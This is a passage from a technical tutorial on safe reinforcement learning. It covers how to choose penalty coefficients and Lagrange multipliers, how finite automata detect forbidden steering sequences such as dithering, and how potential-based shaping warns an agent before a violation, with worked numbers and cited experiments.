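Suppose that on one stretch of track the zigzag collects markers worth 8, four lefts in a row collect 7, and the best path that follows both rules collects 6. A designer begins with a penalty of 1.5 for dithering. The zigzag is now worth 6.5, so the agent turns left four times, and dithering disappears. The designer then adds a penalty of 1.5 for over-actuation. The four lefts are now worth 5.5, so the agent goes back to the zigzag. The penalty for dithering had seemed large enough only because over-actuation had no penalty. The dithering penalty must exceed 2 for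 the agent to follow both rules. Testing every combination of five values for each of the two penalties would take 25 training runs, and a third rule would raise this to 125.

The effect of a safety penalty also depends on the coefficients of ordinary task terms. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) gave a simulated car a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and varied the collision penalty between 1 and 5. A larger collision penalty made the car more cautious. The experiment also varied a per-action penalty between 0 and 0.05. At 0.05, waiting for twenty steps cancels the reward for reaching the goal, so a per-action penalty meant to save time also weakens the effect of the collision penalty.

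### How large is large enough?

A designer might hope to avoid tuning by making λ so large that no unsafe policy can win. Let π be an unsafe policy and π₀ a policy with zero cost. The safe policy wins if J_r(π) − λJ_c(π) is less than J_r(π₀), which means

λ > (J_r(π) − J_r(π₀)) / J_c(π)

The coefficient must exceed this ratio for every unsafe policy. If the designer knows only that returns lie between G_min and G_max, and that an unsafe policy has an expected cost of at least δ, a sufficient value is

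λ > (G_max − G_min) / δ

On a track of 100 rows with markers worth 1, the return lies between 0 and 100. If nothing on the track is random, every path that breaks the rule has a cost of at least 1, so a penalty coefficient of 101 makes every such path worse than driving straight, even if driving straight collects nothing. If a risky action leads to a violation only once in a thousand runs, its expected cost falls to 0.001, and the coefficient must exceed 100,000 to give the same guarantee. The agent keeps its gains on the other 999 runs, so the penalty on the one run that breaks the rule must outweigh them all.

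The bound is rarely usable because it covers the worst case, in which a single violation gains all 100 markers. The zigzag gains only one marker, so any λ above 1 would be enough. Setting λ to 101 risks the same failures as the oversized penalties in the robot experiments. To calculate a tighter bound, the designer would have to know the return of the best safe policy and of every unsafe policy that earns more, and so would already have solved the problem. If no policy has zero cost, perhaps because the vehicle sometimes skids, there is no π₀ to compare with.

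Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more precise condition for a method that penalises cost above a limit. The penalty coefficient must be at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier at the solution of the constrained problem. But that multiplier is also unknown until someone solves the problem.

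### Penalties of 1 and 1,000

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, tested a small penalty of 1 and a very large penalty of 1,000 for each step outside the safe region on two simulated vehicles. The first vehicle had to follow a winding path that swung 2.5 metres to either side, but the safe lane extended only 1.8 metres. The second, a quadrotor, had to fly a vertical loop that rose above a 3-metre ceiling. So on both tasks, the agent could earn more reward by breaking the rule.

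Yun and colleagues compared these penalties with a Lagrange multiplier and with their own method, a safety layer that replaces a dangerous action with the nearest one that still lets the vehicle recover. They trained ten agents with each method and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. An episode counted as safe only if the vehicle never left the safe region.

| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: sideways error | Loop: safe episodes | Loop: position error |
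|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrange multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Safety layer | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The reward formula explains why the small penalty failed on the lane task. When the path is 2.5 metres from the centre, a vehicle at the edge of the lane is 0.7 metres from the path. The formula divides this error by 1.8, squares it and multiplies it by 50, so staying in the lane lowers the vehicle's reward by about 7.6 per step. A penalty of 1 for leaving the lane is too small to outweigh that loss. By this rough calculation, a penalty of about 10 might have been enough, and 1,000 was a hundred times larger than necessary.

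The large penalty worked better than the earlier experiments would suggest. It made the lane task completely safe, but with twice the sideways error. On the loop, it raised the share of safe episodes from 47.3% to 99.9%, and the position error grew by only 0.14 metres, which is within the variation between training runs. The safety layer was more accurate on both tasks, so the large penalty still reduced performance unnecessarily. Yun and colleagues tested no penalty between 1 and 1,000, so their results don't show how much of this loss a better coefficient would have avoided.

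### Letting training adjust the coefficient

The main alternative to choosing λ by hand is to choose a cost limit d and let training find λ. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the average cost and applies the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

where η is a step size. The coefficient rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. A fixed penalty is the special case η = 0.

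Suppose the steering agent has six opportunities per episode to gain a marker by dithering, and its limit is two violations. It takes every opportunity when λ is below 1 and none when λ is above 1. With η = 0.2 and an agent that adapts fully within each round, training proceeds as follows:

| Round | λ | Violations per episode | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | +0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 6 | +0.8 |
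| 3 | 1.6 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 6 | +0.8 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 0 | −0.4 |

From round 3 onwards, the pattern repeats every three rounds. Each cycle averages exactly two violations, as the designer asked, but no single policy has two. If training stops at round 5, the designer gets an agent that dithers at every opportunity.

Real agents often respond more gradually, and the method then works much better. In the classification experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, 15 of 20 step sizes η brought the average probability to the 70% target, and the multiplier λ ended at about 1.83 in nearly all of those runs. Choosing η mattered less than choosing a coefficient because η affects only how quickly λ reaches the right value. Adjusting the multiplier added about 5% to training time in this experiment and less than 2% when they limited the number of active weights.

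The robot results of Tessler and colleagues are less clear-cut. Their multiplier brought five of the six robots to within two percentage points of the torque limit, although three of these ended slightly above it. It also didn't always find a good policy. Without any penalty, the Walker robot met the limit and earned a reward of 3,364, but with the multiplier it earned only 592.

### Oscillation, lag and violations during training

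The multiplier increases only after the cost has risen, so the agent can break the rule for a long time during training. In Achiam and colleagues' Ant-Circle experiment, the ant roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350. The cost then rose sharply, because running made violations more rewarding and the multiplier could not increase quickly enough.

Starting with a high multiplier does not reliably solve the problem. On simpler tasks that used a moving point instead of the ant, Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000, which kept the agent safe but could reduce its return substantially. A high starting value also gives no lasting protection, because the multiplier may have fallen by the time the agent discovers a new way to increase its return by breaking the rule.

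A limit of zero causes a different problem, because the multiplier can only rise. Costs are never negative, so neither is J_c − d. The multiplier's final value then depends on the step size and the length of training, which the designer chooses. Yun and colleagues compared a multiplier with a zero limit to the fixed penalty of 1,000, and the multiplier was much less safe.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the oscillation in terms of control engineering. The ordinary update adds up all past errors, which engineers call integral control. After a long period of violations, this sum stays high even when the agent has become safe, so the multiplier overshoots. Their PID method adds a proportional term and a derivative term:

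λ = max(0, K_P·e + K_I·Σe + K_D·Δ)

Here, e is the current excess of cost over the limit, Σe is the sum of all excesses so far, and Δ is the latest change in cost. The proportional term reacts at once. With K_P = 0.1, an excess of 4 adds 0.4 to the multiplier, and this amount disappears as soon as the excess does. The derivative term raises the multiplier while the cost is still climbing towards the limit.

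Stooke and colleagues reported the best results up to then on Safety Gym, a set of simulated safety tasks. Later comparisons were less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID method and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID, 16.7 with the ordinary multiplier and 19.9 with no safety method. However, 1% of episodes had a cost above 83 with PID, compared with 68 with no safety method, so PID's worst episodes were worse despite its lower average.

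*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared the two on nine tasks with a cost limit of 25. PID had a higher return on all five walking and swimming tasks but a lower return on all four navigation tasks. Its return on Hopper was 1,579 against 607, but on a task where a point moves to a goal it was 6.4 against 21.8. One possible reason is that K_P, K_I and K_D also need tuning for each kind of task.

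Belouadah and colleagues propose a method that adds an immediate correction whenever the cost exceeds the limit. The correction is gentler where a small change in the policy has a large effect on the cost, so that training does not overshoot. The method had the highest return within the limit on all four navigation tasks. However, it adds another number to choose, the strength of the correction. They used 0.85 for the walking and swimming tasks and 0.3 for navigation, and they also offer a formula that sets it automatically.

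### When a fixed penalty is the better choice

A fixed coefficient is appropriate when the designer wants a trade-off. Ramirez and colleagues recommend limits for requirements that are not negotiable, but they accept penalties for preferences and for quantities that have no clear threshold. If the only objection to dithering is that each occurrence causes steering wear equivalent to 0.3 markers, the right coefficient is 0.3, and an agent that dithers to gain a whole marker is making the correct decision. A limit of two violations per episode would be arbitrary, since it would forbid a third even when the gain outweighed the wear.

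Penalties are also simpler to use, because they work with any standard training algorithm and often need only moderate tuning to produce acceptable behaviour. But acceptable behaviour on average would not be enough if dithering could throw the vehicle off the road. Ramirez and colleagues add that a coefficient makes it easy to relax such a requirement without anyone noticing. Lowering λ from 2 to 0.5 lets the steering agent dither again, but looks like routine tuning. Raising d from 0 to 2 has a similar effect, but anyone who reads the specification can see that the rule has changed.

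## How does an automaton recognise a forbidden sequence and charge for it?

An automaton penalty keeps the formula r′ = r − λc and changes only the definition of c, which is now 1 whenever the automaton reaches a violation.

### One step through the pipeline

Suppose the steering vehicle has just gone left, right, left, and the agent now picks right. In the design of Quint and colleagues, the following happens:

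1. The translation function receives the environment's state and the chosen action, and returns a symbol. For this rule it ignores the state and returns R.
2. The automaton is in a state that stands for "left, right, left". It reads R and moves to its violation state.
3. The violation state has a cost of 1, so the agent's reward falls by λ. In the simplest version, every other state has a cost of 0.
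4. The agent's next observation contains the automaton's new state as well as the lane, the row and the track ahead.

After a violation, the automaton returns to its start state. Each rule has its own automaton and its own translation function, so a designer can write a rule about a single joint of a robot without mentioning the other joints.

### The dithering automaton

A deterministic finite automaton has five parts, (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F):

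- Q is a finite set of states.
- Σ is the alphabet, the finite set of symbols that the automaton can read.
- δ: Q × Σ → Q is the transition function, which gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol.
- q₀ is the start state.
- F ⊂ Q is the set of accepting states.

"Accepting" usually suggests approval, but here an accepting state marks a violation, because the automaton's job is to recognise forbidden sequences.

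For the steering agent, Σ contains L (left), R (right) and S (straight). Quint and colleagues write the dithering pattern as the regular expression .\*(ℓr)², which matches any actions followed by left, right, left, right. An automaton that also covers the mirror image needs six states for the partial patterns (L, R, LR, RL, LRL and RLR), plus a start state and a violation state. The table below comes from working through the two patterns, not from their paper.

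| Current state | Reads L | Reads R | Reads S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | L | R | Start |
| L | L | LR | Start |
| R | RL | R | Start |
| LR | LRL | R | Start |
| RL | L | RLR | Start |
| LRL | L | **Violation** | Start |
| RLR | **Violation** | R | Start |
| Violation | L | R | Start |

The automaton always keeps the longest run of recent steps that could still grow into a forbidden pattern. After left, right, left, for example, a second left breaks the pattern, but that left may also begin a new one. The automaton therefore moves to L and not to the start. Here is how it processes a run of eight steps:

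| Step | Symbol | State afterwards | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | Start | 0 |
| 2 | L | L | 0 |
| 3 | L | L | 0 |
| 4 | R | LR | 0 |
| 5 | L | LRL | 0 |
| 6 | R | Violation | 1 |
| 7 | L | L | 0 |
| 8 | R | LR | 0 |

Steps 5 to 8 are left, right, left, right, but they incur no penalty because the automaton reset after step 6. A vehicle that zigzags for twelve steps without a break incurs three penalties, on steps 4, 8 and 12. If the automaton kept its memory of earlier steps after a violation, every step from the fourth onwards would complete one of the two patterns, giving nine penalties. The total penalty would then be three times as large for the same λ, so the designer has to decide how to count violations before choosing λ.

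### The over-actuation automaton

The rule against four identical moves in a row needs a state for each count:

| Current state | Reads L | Reads R | Reads S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | L1 | R1 | Start |
| L1 | L2 | R1 | Start |
| L2 | L3 | R1 | Start |
| L3 | **Violation** | R1 | Start |
| R1 | L1 | R2 | Start |
| R2 | L1 | R3 | Start |
| R3 | L1 | **Violation** | Start |
| Violation | L1 | R1 | Start |

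This automaton penalises exactly the behaviour that the squared-difference penalty missed. It applies a penalty of λ after four lefts in a row, but none if a different move follows the third left. A rule that forbids n identical moves in a row needs 2n states, so each extra move in the limit adds only two states.

### Why the agent must observe the automaton's state

State augmentation solves the parked cart problem because the agent now observes the pair (s, q), where s is the environment's state and q is the automaton's. The value of q is LRL on the route where a right turn would complete the pattern and L on the other route.

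The general argument is short. Let f be the translation function. When the agent takes action a, the automaton moves to

q′ = δ(q, f(s, a))

and the cost depends only on q′. The current pair and the action therefore determine both the cost and the automaton's next state, while the environment's next state depends on s and a as before. Nothing further back in the history matters, so the pair has the Markov property and standard learning algorithms apply. The argument requires f to use only the current state and action. Quint and colleagues allow translation functions that look at the whole history so far, and any memory inside such a function stays hidden from the agent unless the designer adds that to the observation too.

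Quint and colleagues tried three ways of presenting the history to the agent. One-hot encoding gives the agent one number per automaton state, 1 for the current state and 0 for the others. An embedding replaces this with three numbers, chosen before training by random walks through the automaton so that neighbouring states receive similar values. The third method leaves the automaton out and shows the agent its last ten actions.

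Ten actions are not enough to identify every violation of a four-step pattern, because matching restarts after each violation. In an unbroken zigzag that begins with a left, steering right incurs a penalty on step 12 but not on step 14. The same ten actions precede both steps, and a longer window would have the same problem in a longer zigzag. The automaton's state distinguishes the two cases, because it is LRL before step 12 and L before step 14.

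### A counter is already an automaton

A programmer could enforce the over-actuation rule without a formal language. The code would store the direction of the last turn and a count. It would raise the count when the vehicle turned the same way again, set it to 1 when the direction changed and to 0 when the vehicle went straight, and subtract λ when the count reached four. Each possible combination of direction and count corresponds to a state of the automaton, and the code moves between combinations as the automaton moves between states. In general, any deterministic code that reads one symbol per step and stores one of finitely many values is a finite automaton, with the stored values as its states and the update code as δ.

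For the game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, Quint and colleagues wrote a rule against letting the paddle lag too far behind the ball. The rule's automaton, which they call "a simple counter", counts successive frames in which the paddle is too far to one side and isn't moving back, and reports a violation at three.

Careful code could therefore detect anything that an automaton can. One advantage of an automaton is that its memory has a definite, finite form, which the designer can give to the agent. The designer could also give the agent a counter from the reward code, but may not do so if they think of the counter as part of the reward, and the agent then faces penalties that it cannot predict.

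A second advantage is that software can check the rule without running the agent. To compare two versions of a rule, a program can follow both automata at once and search for a sequence that only one reports. The search always finishes because there are finitely many pairs of states. Quint and colleagues point out that designers can also apply model checking, the standard technique for proving properties of finite-state systems, whatever algorithm later trains the agent.

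The explicit form also lets an agent learn more from each step. Sun (2023), in *Exploiting Reward Machines with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Domains*, describes counterfactual experience, a method that generates synthetic experience for other automaton states. If the vehicle steers right from lane 2 with the automaton in state L, the algorithm can work out the penalty for the same move in state LRL and train on that as well. The agent can learn about the penalty without dithering, as long as the automaton's state doesn't affect how the vehicle moves.

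None of these advantages applies to a rule about a single step. Quint and colleagues' "dangerzone" rule for the game Space Invaders forbids failing to dodge when an enemy bullet is less than 12 pixels away. Whether a step breaks this rule depends only on the bullet's position and the player's action. An automaton for it needs no memory of earlier steps, and a one-line penalty would apply at the same moments.

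### Missing arrows

Designers usually draw an automaton as circles joined by arrows. To keep the drawing readable, Quint and colleagues show only some of the arrows in their dithering automaton and send every transition not shown back to the start. This convention matches their regular expression only if the drawing includes two easily forgotten arrows. Another left must lead from state L back to L, and from state LRL to L.

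Consider what happens without them. An automaton with only the four arrows that advance the pattern, and with everything else returning to the start, misses the sequence left, left, right, left, right, although its last four steps are exactly the forbidden ones:

| Symbol | Automaton with all arrows | Automaton with only the advancing arrows |
|---|---|---|
| L | L | L |
| L | L | Start |
| R | LR | Start |
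| L | LRL | L |
| R | **Violation** | LR |

The second left sends the incomplete automaton back to the start, so it loses the step that began the forbidden pattern. An agent could exploit this indefinitely by repeating left, left, right, left, right, right. It would stay within three lanes and dither once every six steps without ever incurring a penalty. A search over pairs of states finds the error quickly because the two automata have five states each, which leaves at most 25 pairs to check. The table shows the shortest sequence on which they differ.

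*Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar, 2022) uses the same convention for a warehouse robot that must not make a U-turn, defined as two lefts or two rights in a row. If the designer draws only the arrows for those two patterns, the automaton misses the sequence left, right, right, because the first right sends it back to the start. The paper lists that sequence as forbidden, so the designer must also draw an arrow from "just turned left" to "just turned right" before applying the convention.

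### Neutral steps between swerves

A correct automaton can still enforce a poor rule. In the dithering table, every straight step returns the automaton to its start state. The vehicle can therefore repeat left, right, left, straight, right, left, right, straight for the whole track, swerving on six of every eight steps without penalty. The over-actuation rule has the same gap, since it allows three lefts, a straight and three more lefts. When λ is large, an agent has a strong incentive to find such sequences.

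The designer could instead let a straight step leave the automaton's state unchanged. Raman and colleagues do this for picking up and dropping an item, so a robot that turns left, picks up a box and turns left again has still made a U-turn. Driving forward does reset their automaton. For the steering agent, ignoring every straight step goes too far, because the automaton would count four lane changes in alternate directions as dithering even if there were fifty straight steps between one change and the next.

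As a compromise, the automaton can tolerate up to k straight steps between swerves and reset after one more. It then needs k + 1 versions of each partial pattern, for a total of 6(k + 1) + 2 states. With k = 2, it has 20 states instead of 8. The agent can still avoid the penalty by going straight three times between swerves, but it then changes lanes less often, which may be all the designer wanted. It can also repeat left, left, right, right, which swings the vehicle across two lanes at a time without matching either pattern.

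### Thresholds in continuous control

A steering wheel or a robot joint takes real-valued commands, so the translation function has to divide them into a finite number of symbols. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Quint and colleagues translate every negative joint force into "left" and every positive one into "right". Alternating between +0.01 and −0.01 therefore counts as dithering, although the joint barely moves, while alternating between 0.05 and 1 does not, because both forces are positive.

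The designer could treat small forces as neutral, but the agent could then exploit the threshold. If any force smaller than 0.1 is neutral and a neutral step resets the automaton, the agent can avoid the penalty by applying a force of 0.09 on one step in every four.

Rounding also makes the rule less exact. In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, Quint and colleagues divide the actions into steps of 0.2 and forbid a total force above 4.0 over three time steps. If the translation function rounds each joint's force to the nearest multiple of 0.2, each value can be off by up to 0.1, and the total of six values by up to 0.6. The agent may therefore incur a penalty at a true total of 3.7 or avoid one at 4.5.

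Rounding in finer steps reduces the error but enlarges the automaton. To add up the force over the latest three time steps, the automaton must store the totals of the previous two. Each joint's force has a maximum size of 1, so the total for one time step has 11 possible values in steps of 0.2, and the automaton needs 11² = 121 states besides the violation state. Steps of 0.1 would raise this to 21² = 441. Adding up five time steps in steps of 0.2 would require 11⁴ = 14,641 states. An automaton is therefore awkward for rules about sums of real numbers, since a hand-written penalty could store the last few numbers and add them without rounding.

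### Several automata at once

HalfCheetah has six joints, and the dithering rule applies to each separately. With an eight-state automaton per joint, there are 8⁶ = 262,144 combinations of automaton states. Whether this matters depends on how the agent learns. Raman and colleagues store a separate table of action values for every combination, so each added automaton multiplies the memory they need. A neural network that receives each automaton's state as a one-hot vector needs only 6 × 8 = 48 extra inputs. It must still learn how to act in the combinations that occur, but it can apply what it learns about one joint's automaton whatever states the others are in.

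Many combinations of states may also be impossible. If the steering agent follows both the dithering and over-actuation rules, the two tables allow 64 pairs of states, but only 15 can occur, because a vehicle that has just turned left three times cannot also be in the middle of a zigzag.

Writing the rule can be harder than running it. In the game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine in eight directions, and Quint and colleagues forbid any sequence of up to four moves that brings it back to where it began. They used a Python script to generate the regular expression for this rule, which is 7,320 characters long. The automaton is still manageable because it has to track at most the last three moves, so 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585 states and a violation state are enough. But ordinary code that adds up the last few displacements and checks for zero would be much shorter than the regular expression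 and easier to read.

The long pattern is also stricter than the one-dimensional rule. Moving up then down, or right then left, is a violation because it returns the submarine to its starting point. The one-dimensional rule allows a single correction of this kind and penalises only the second in a row. Few readers would notice this difference in 7,320 characters, but a program could find it by searching the automaton for its shortest violation.

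### When the translation function is wrong

We have assumed so far that the automaton receives the correct symbols. This is realistic for rules about the agent's own actions, because the software has direct access to the chosen action, but rules about the outside world depend on perception. In the Breakout rule, the translation function uses simple image processing to locate the ball and the paddle. If it fails to report the lag in even one frame, the counter resets and the automaton misses the violation.

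If a sensor misreads 5% of the vehicle's turns as straight, each independently, it reads four lefts in a row correctly with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. The automaton therefore misses about one in five such runs. The error is temporary, because the next straight step returns the automaton to its correct state regardless of earlier misreadings.

Rules that depend on events further in the past are more vulnerable to detection errors. Under the rule against turning left after a warning sign, one missed sign leaves the automaton in the wrong state until another sign appears. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) warns that the agent's estimate of the automaton's state may quickly diverge from the true state in this way. In its example, an agent must dig up gold and take it to a depot. If it mistakes another mineral for gold, it goes to the depot too early and fails the task.

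One remedy is to replace the single current state with a probability for each state. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, update these probabilities after every step. They combine three things: how likely each true symbol was, which state it would lead to, and how likely the detector was to report what it did. For the warning sign, suppose that 5% of steps pass a sign, that the detector reports 90% of real signs, and that it raises a false alarm on 1% of the other steps. If the vehicle was certainly not under a warning before and the detector now reports a sign, the probability that a warning applies is

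(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.83

Parac and Ardon include the probabilities in the agent's observation and base the reward on the change in the expected total, whereas an ordinary automaton would treat the warning as certain. The penalty for a left turn at this point would therefore be about 0.83λ.

Parac and Ardon also use knowledge about the world to catch the detector's errors. If a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a report of an open drawer cannot advance the automaton while the drawer is still locked. The method still requires some manual work. To estimate the detector's error rates, they compare its output with correct labels on a sample of recorded runs, and a person or another system has to supply those labels.

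### Temporal logic and reward machines

Quint and colleagues built on several years of work in which automata compute rewards. They cite a 2017 paper by Camacho, Chen, Sanner and McIlraith that goes from linear temporal logic to automata-based reward shaping. Linear temporal logic extends "and", "or" and "not" with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". The rule against left, right, left, right becomes

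always not (L and next (R and next (L and next R)))

and software can compile such a formula into an automaton, with all the necessary arrows. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018) pairs each formula with a number, which the agent receives as a reward whenever its history so far satisfies the formula. A safety penalty is then a formula for the forbidden behaviour paired with −λ.

Compilation can produce very large automata. In *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019) note that for one common type of deterministic automaton, the number of states can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, on the scale of 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. They use a different type that stays smaller for many formulas. They are concerned with properties of endless behaviour, such as visiting a place again and again. A rule like the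 one against dithering is simpler, because a finite stretch of behaviour can break it, and an ordinary finite automaton can recognise the violation.

The best-known relative of the automaton penalty is the reward machine, a finite automaton that outputs a reward on each transition, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that must visit a coffee machine and then an office. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the office only if it has already been to the coffee machine, so the reward depends on the past, like a dithering penalty. Quint and colleagues' automaton is a reward machine that outputs −λ on transitions into a violation state and 0 on all others, with the environment's own reward added on top. Most reward machines describe the task itself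 and guide the agent through its stages, whereas a safety automaton describes only what the agent must avoid.

### Who writes the automaton?

In Quint and colleagues' experiments, the designers wrote the rules themselves. This works well for a short pattern that somebody can state in advance. Researchers have since tried to obtain automata from language models, the agent's experience and demonstrations.

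*ARM-FM* (2025) uses foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models, to turn a task description in ordinary language into a reward machine. According to Parac and Ardon, ARM-FM takes the translation function from the environment's source code, which isn't available when the input comes from a real-world camera. In their system, RM-VLM, a language model writes the reward machine and a vision-language model labels the images. RM-VLM completed more tasks than other methods that take rewards from vision-language models, in tests on a grid world, robotic manipulation and 3D object collection. These tests didn't cover safety rules, where an omission such as a missing arrow would be harder to notice because the agent would just receive fewer penalties.

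Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, learns the reward machine from the agent's own runs. Earlier methods, including one by Xu and colleagues from 2020, mostly assumed a translation function that never makes mistakes. Prob-IRM gives more weight to runs whose symbols are more certain, and learns a new machine whenever a run contradicts the current one. It performed about as well as hand-written reward machines and better than a recurrent neural network, which builds its own memory of the past. However, learning this way requires knowing which runs succeeded and which ended in failure. For a rule such as the one against dithering, someone would first have to label the runs that broke it.

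Learning the rule from demonstrations avoids this requirement. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) start with recordings of an expert who follows an unstated rule, and search for a temporal-logic formula that explains what the expert avoids. A genetic algorithm combines and mutates candidate formulas. A formula scores zero if any demonstration violates it. Otherwise, it scores higher the more often the agent's earlier policies violate it, and loses points for length. The agent then learns a new policy under the best formula, with the state of the formula's automaton added to its observation. The search resumes with the new policy's behaviour as a further example of what the expert avoids.

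In one navigation task, the true rule was to stay more than 0.2 from red regions at all times, and more than 0.25 from blue ones until coming within 0.08 of a green one. Using 20 demonstrations, the search estimated these distances as 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081. The table shows how often agents broke the true rule in runs that obeyed the learned one, so these violations come from errors in the learned rule.

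| Task | Runs that broke the true rule |
|---|---|
| Avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 1.3% |
| Visit red, green and blue in order | 18.5% |
| Press on a surface only between two points | 0% |
| Keep a peg in contact while inserting it | 11.2% |

These are examples of learned formulas, and results across all runs were worse. When Cho and colleagues trained agents to insert the peg into holes tilted at new angles, 63.3% of runs broke the true rule at least once. They attribute this partly to the training method, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier and so lets the agent accept some violations in return for more reward, and partly to the measure, which counts a run as a failure after a single bad step.

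Cho and colleagues also differ from Quint and colleagues in spreading the cost of a violation evenly over all the steps of the run, so the automaton gives the agent a memory but does not determine when that cost is applied. A further risk of learning a rule from demonstrations is that an expert may avoid something out of habit and not because it is forbidden. If every demonstrator of the steering task happened to pass obstacles on the left, a rule against passing on the right would fit the recordings perfectly.

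## Can the automaton warn the agent before the violation happens?

A designer can penalise the step that completes a forbidden pattern and also attach small penalties to the earlier steps. When the automaton moves away from a violation, the agent regains the reward it lost on those earlier steps.

The reason to warn the agent early is that it learns slowly from a sparse cost, one that is zero on almost every step. If the vehicle steers at random and the automaton resets after each violation, the agent receives a penalty once every 60 steps on average. That penalty directly affects only the agent's estimate for the last move, a right turn after left, right, left. The earlier moves look harmless to the agent until it has gone through them several more times.

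Designers can raise λ to give the rare penalty more weight, but Quint and colleagues warn that large penalties may make the agent too cautious early in training, so it explores too little.

### Charging for every approach

A simple remedy is a hand-written cost for getting closer to danger. *AutoCost* (2023) tested one for robots that must avoid hazards:

c = max(d(sₜ₋₁) − d(sₜ), 0)

where d is the distance to the nearest hazard. The robot pays for every step towards a hazard and gets nothing back for retreating. With CPO, the constrained training algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, the robot quickly stopped violating the rule, but it also earned less reward. *AutoCost* reports that several other hand-designed costs also failed to combine zero violations with satisfactory reward.

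The steering agent would have the same problem. A left followed by a right takes the automaton two states closer to a violation, and both moves reduce the agent's reward. If driving straight on afterwards doesn't restore that reward, the agent is penalized for ordinary corrections.

One-sided rewards fail in the opposite direction. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* traces well-known failures of this kind to rewards that are not potential-based.

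### Why potential-based terms cancel

A potential-based term has the form F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so the agent gains the potential of each state it enters and loses the potential of each state it leaves. Over three steps, with Φₜ for the potential at step t, the discounted terms add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Φ₁ and Φ₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Over N steps the sum is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the episode never ends, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. This changes every policy's return by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The terms cancel only if the γ in the formula is the agent's discount factor.

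*Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves the result through the values of single actions. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and behaves optimally afterwards. It satisfies

Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives

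Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the same equation for an agent whose reward is r + F. Its action values are therefore Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s), and because Φ(s) doesn't depend on a, the best action in each state is the same as before. The shift is the same for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal, which matters because neural networks rarely reach the exact optimum.

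Conversely, any added reward term that isn't potential-based changes the best policy in some environments, unless the designer can assume more about the environment.

### A potential for automaton states

Quint and colleagues add a potential-based term to the cost, with a potential that depends on the automaton's state q instead of the environment's:

G′ = G(qₜ) + β(γΦ(qₜ) − Φ(qₜ₋₁))

G is the original cost, which is usually 1 at a violation and 0 elsewhere, and β sets the size of the warnings relative to it. The agent trains on r − λG′. The potential is

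Φ(q) = (1/2)^(T(q)/B)

where T(q) is the expected number of steps from state q to the next violation under the current policy, and B is a baseline. The potential is close to 1 when a violation is imminent and halves for every B steps that the violation is further away. Quint and colleagues set B to the length of an episode divided by the cost limit, and found that the exact value mattered little.

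Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps and the limit is 25 violations, so B is 40. A state with an expected 4 steps to a violation has a potential of 0.933, one with 40 steps has 0.5, and one with 400 steps has 0.001. With γ = 0.99 and β = 1, the added costs are:

| Expected steps to a violation, before and after the move | Added cost |
|---|---|
| 400 → 40 | +0.494 |
| 40 → 4 | +0.424 |
| 4 → 400 | −0.932 |
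| 4 → 4 | −0.009 |

An agent that approaches a violation in two moves and then backs away receives penalties of 0.494 and 0.424, then a reward of 0.932. After discounting, these sum to almost exactly zero. The reward in the last row, for lingering near a violation, only compensates the agent for receiving the reward for backing away later.

These warnings do not increase the overall penalty. At λ = 0.5, the steering agent preferred the zigzag, and it still does for any β if the potential terms cancel properly, because those terms then shift the value of every path by the same amount. Only λ determines whether the ordinary penalty, G, is large enough to change the best policy.

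### How much warning does a short pattern give?

Bienhoff (2020), in *Formal Language Constraints in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Vehicles*, describes a simpler potential:

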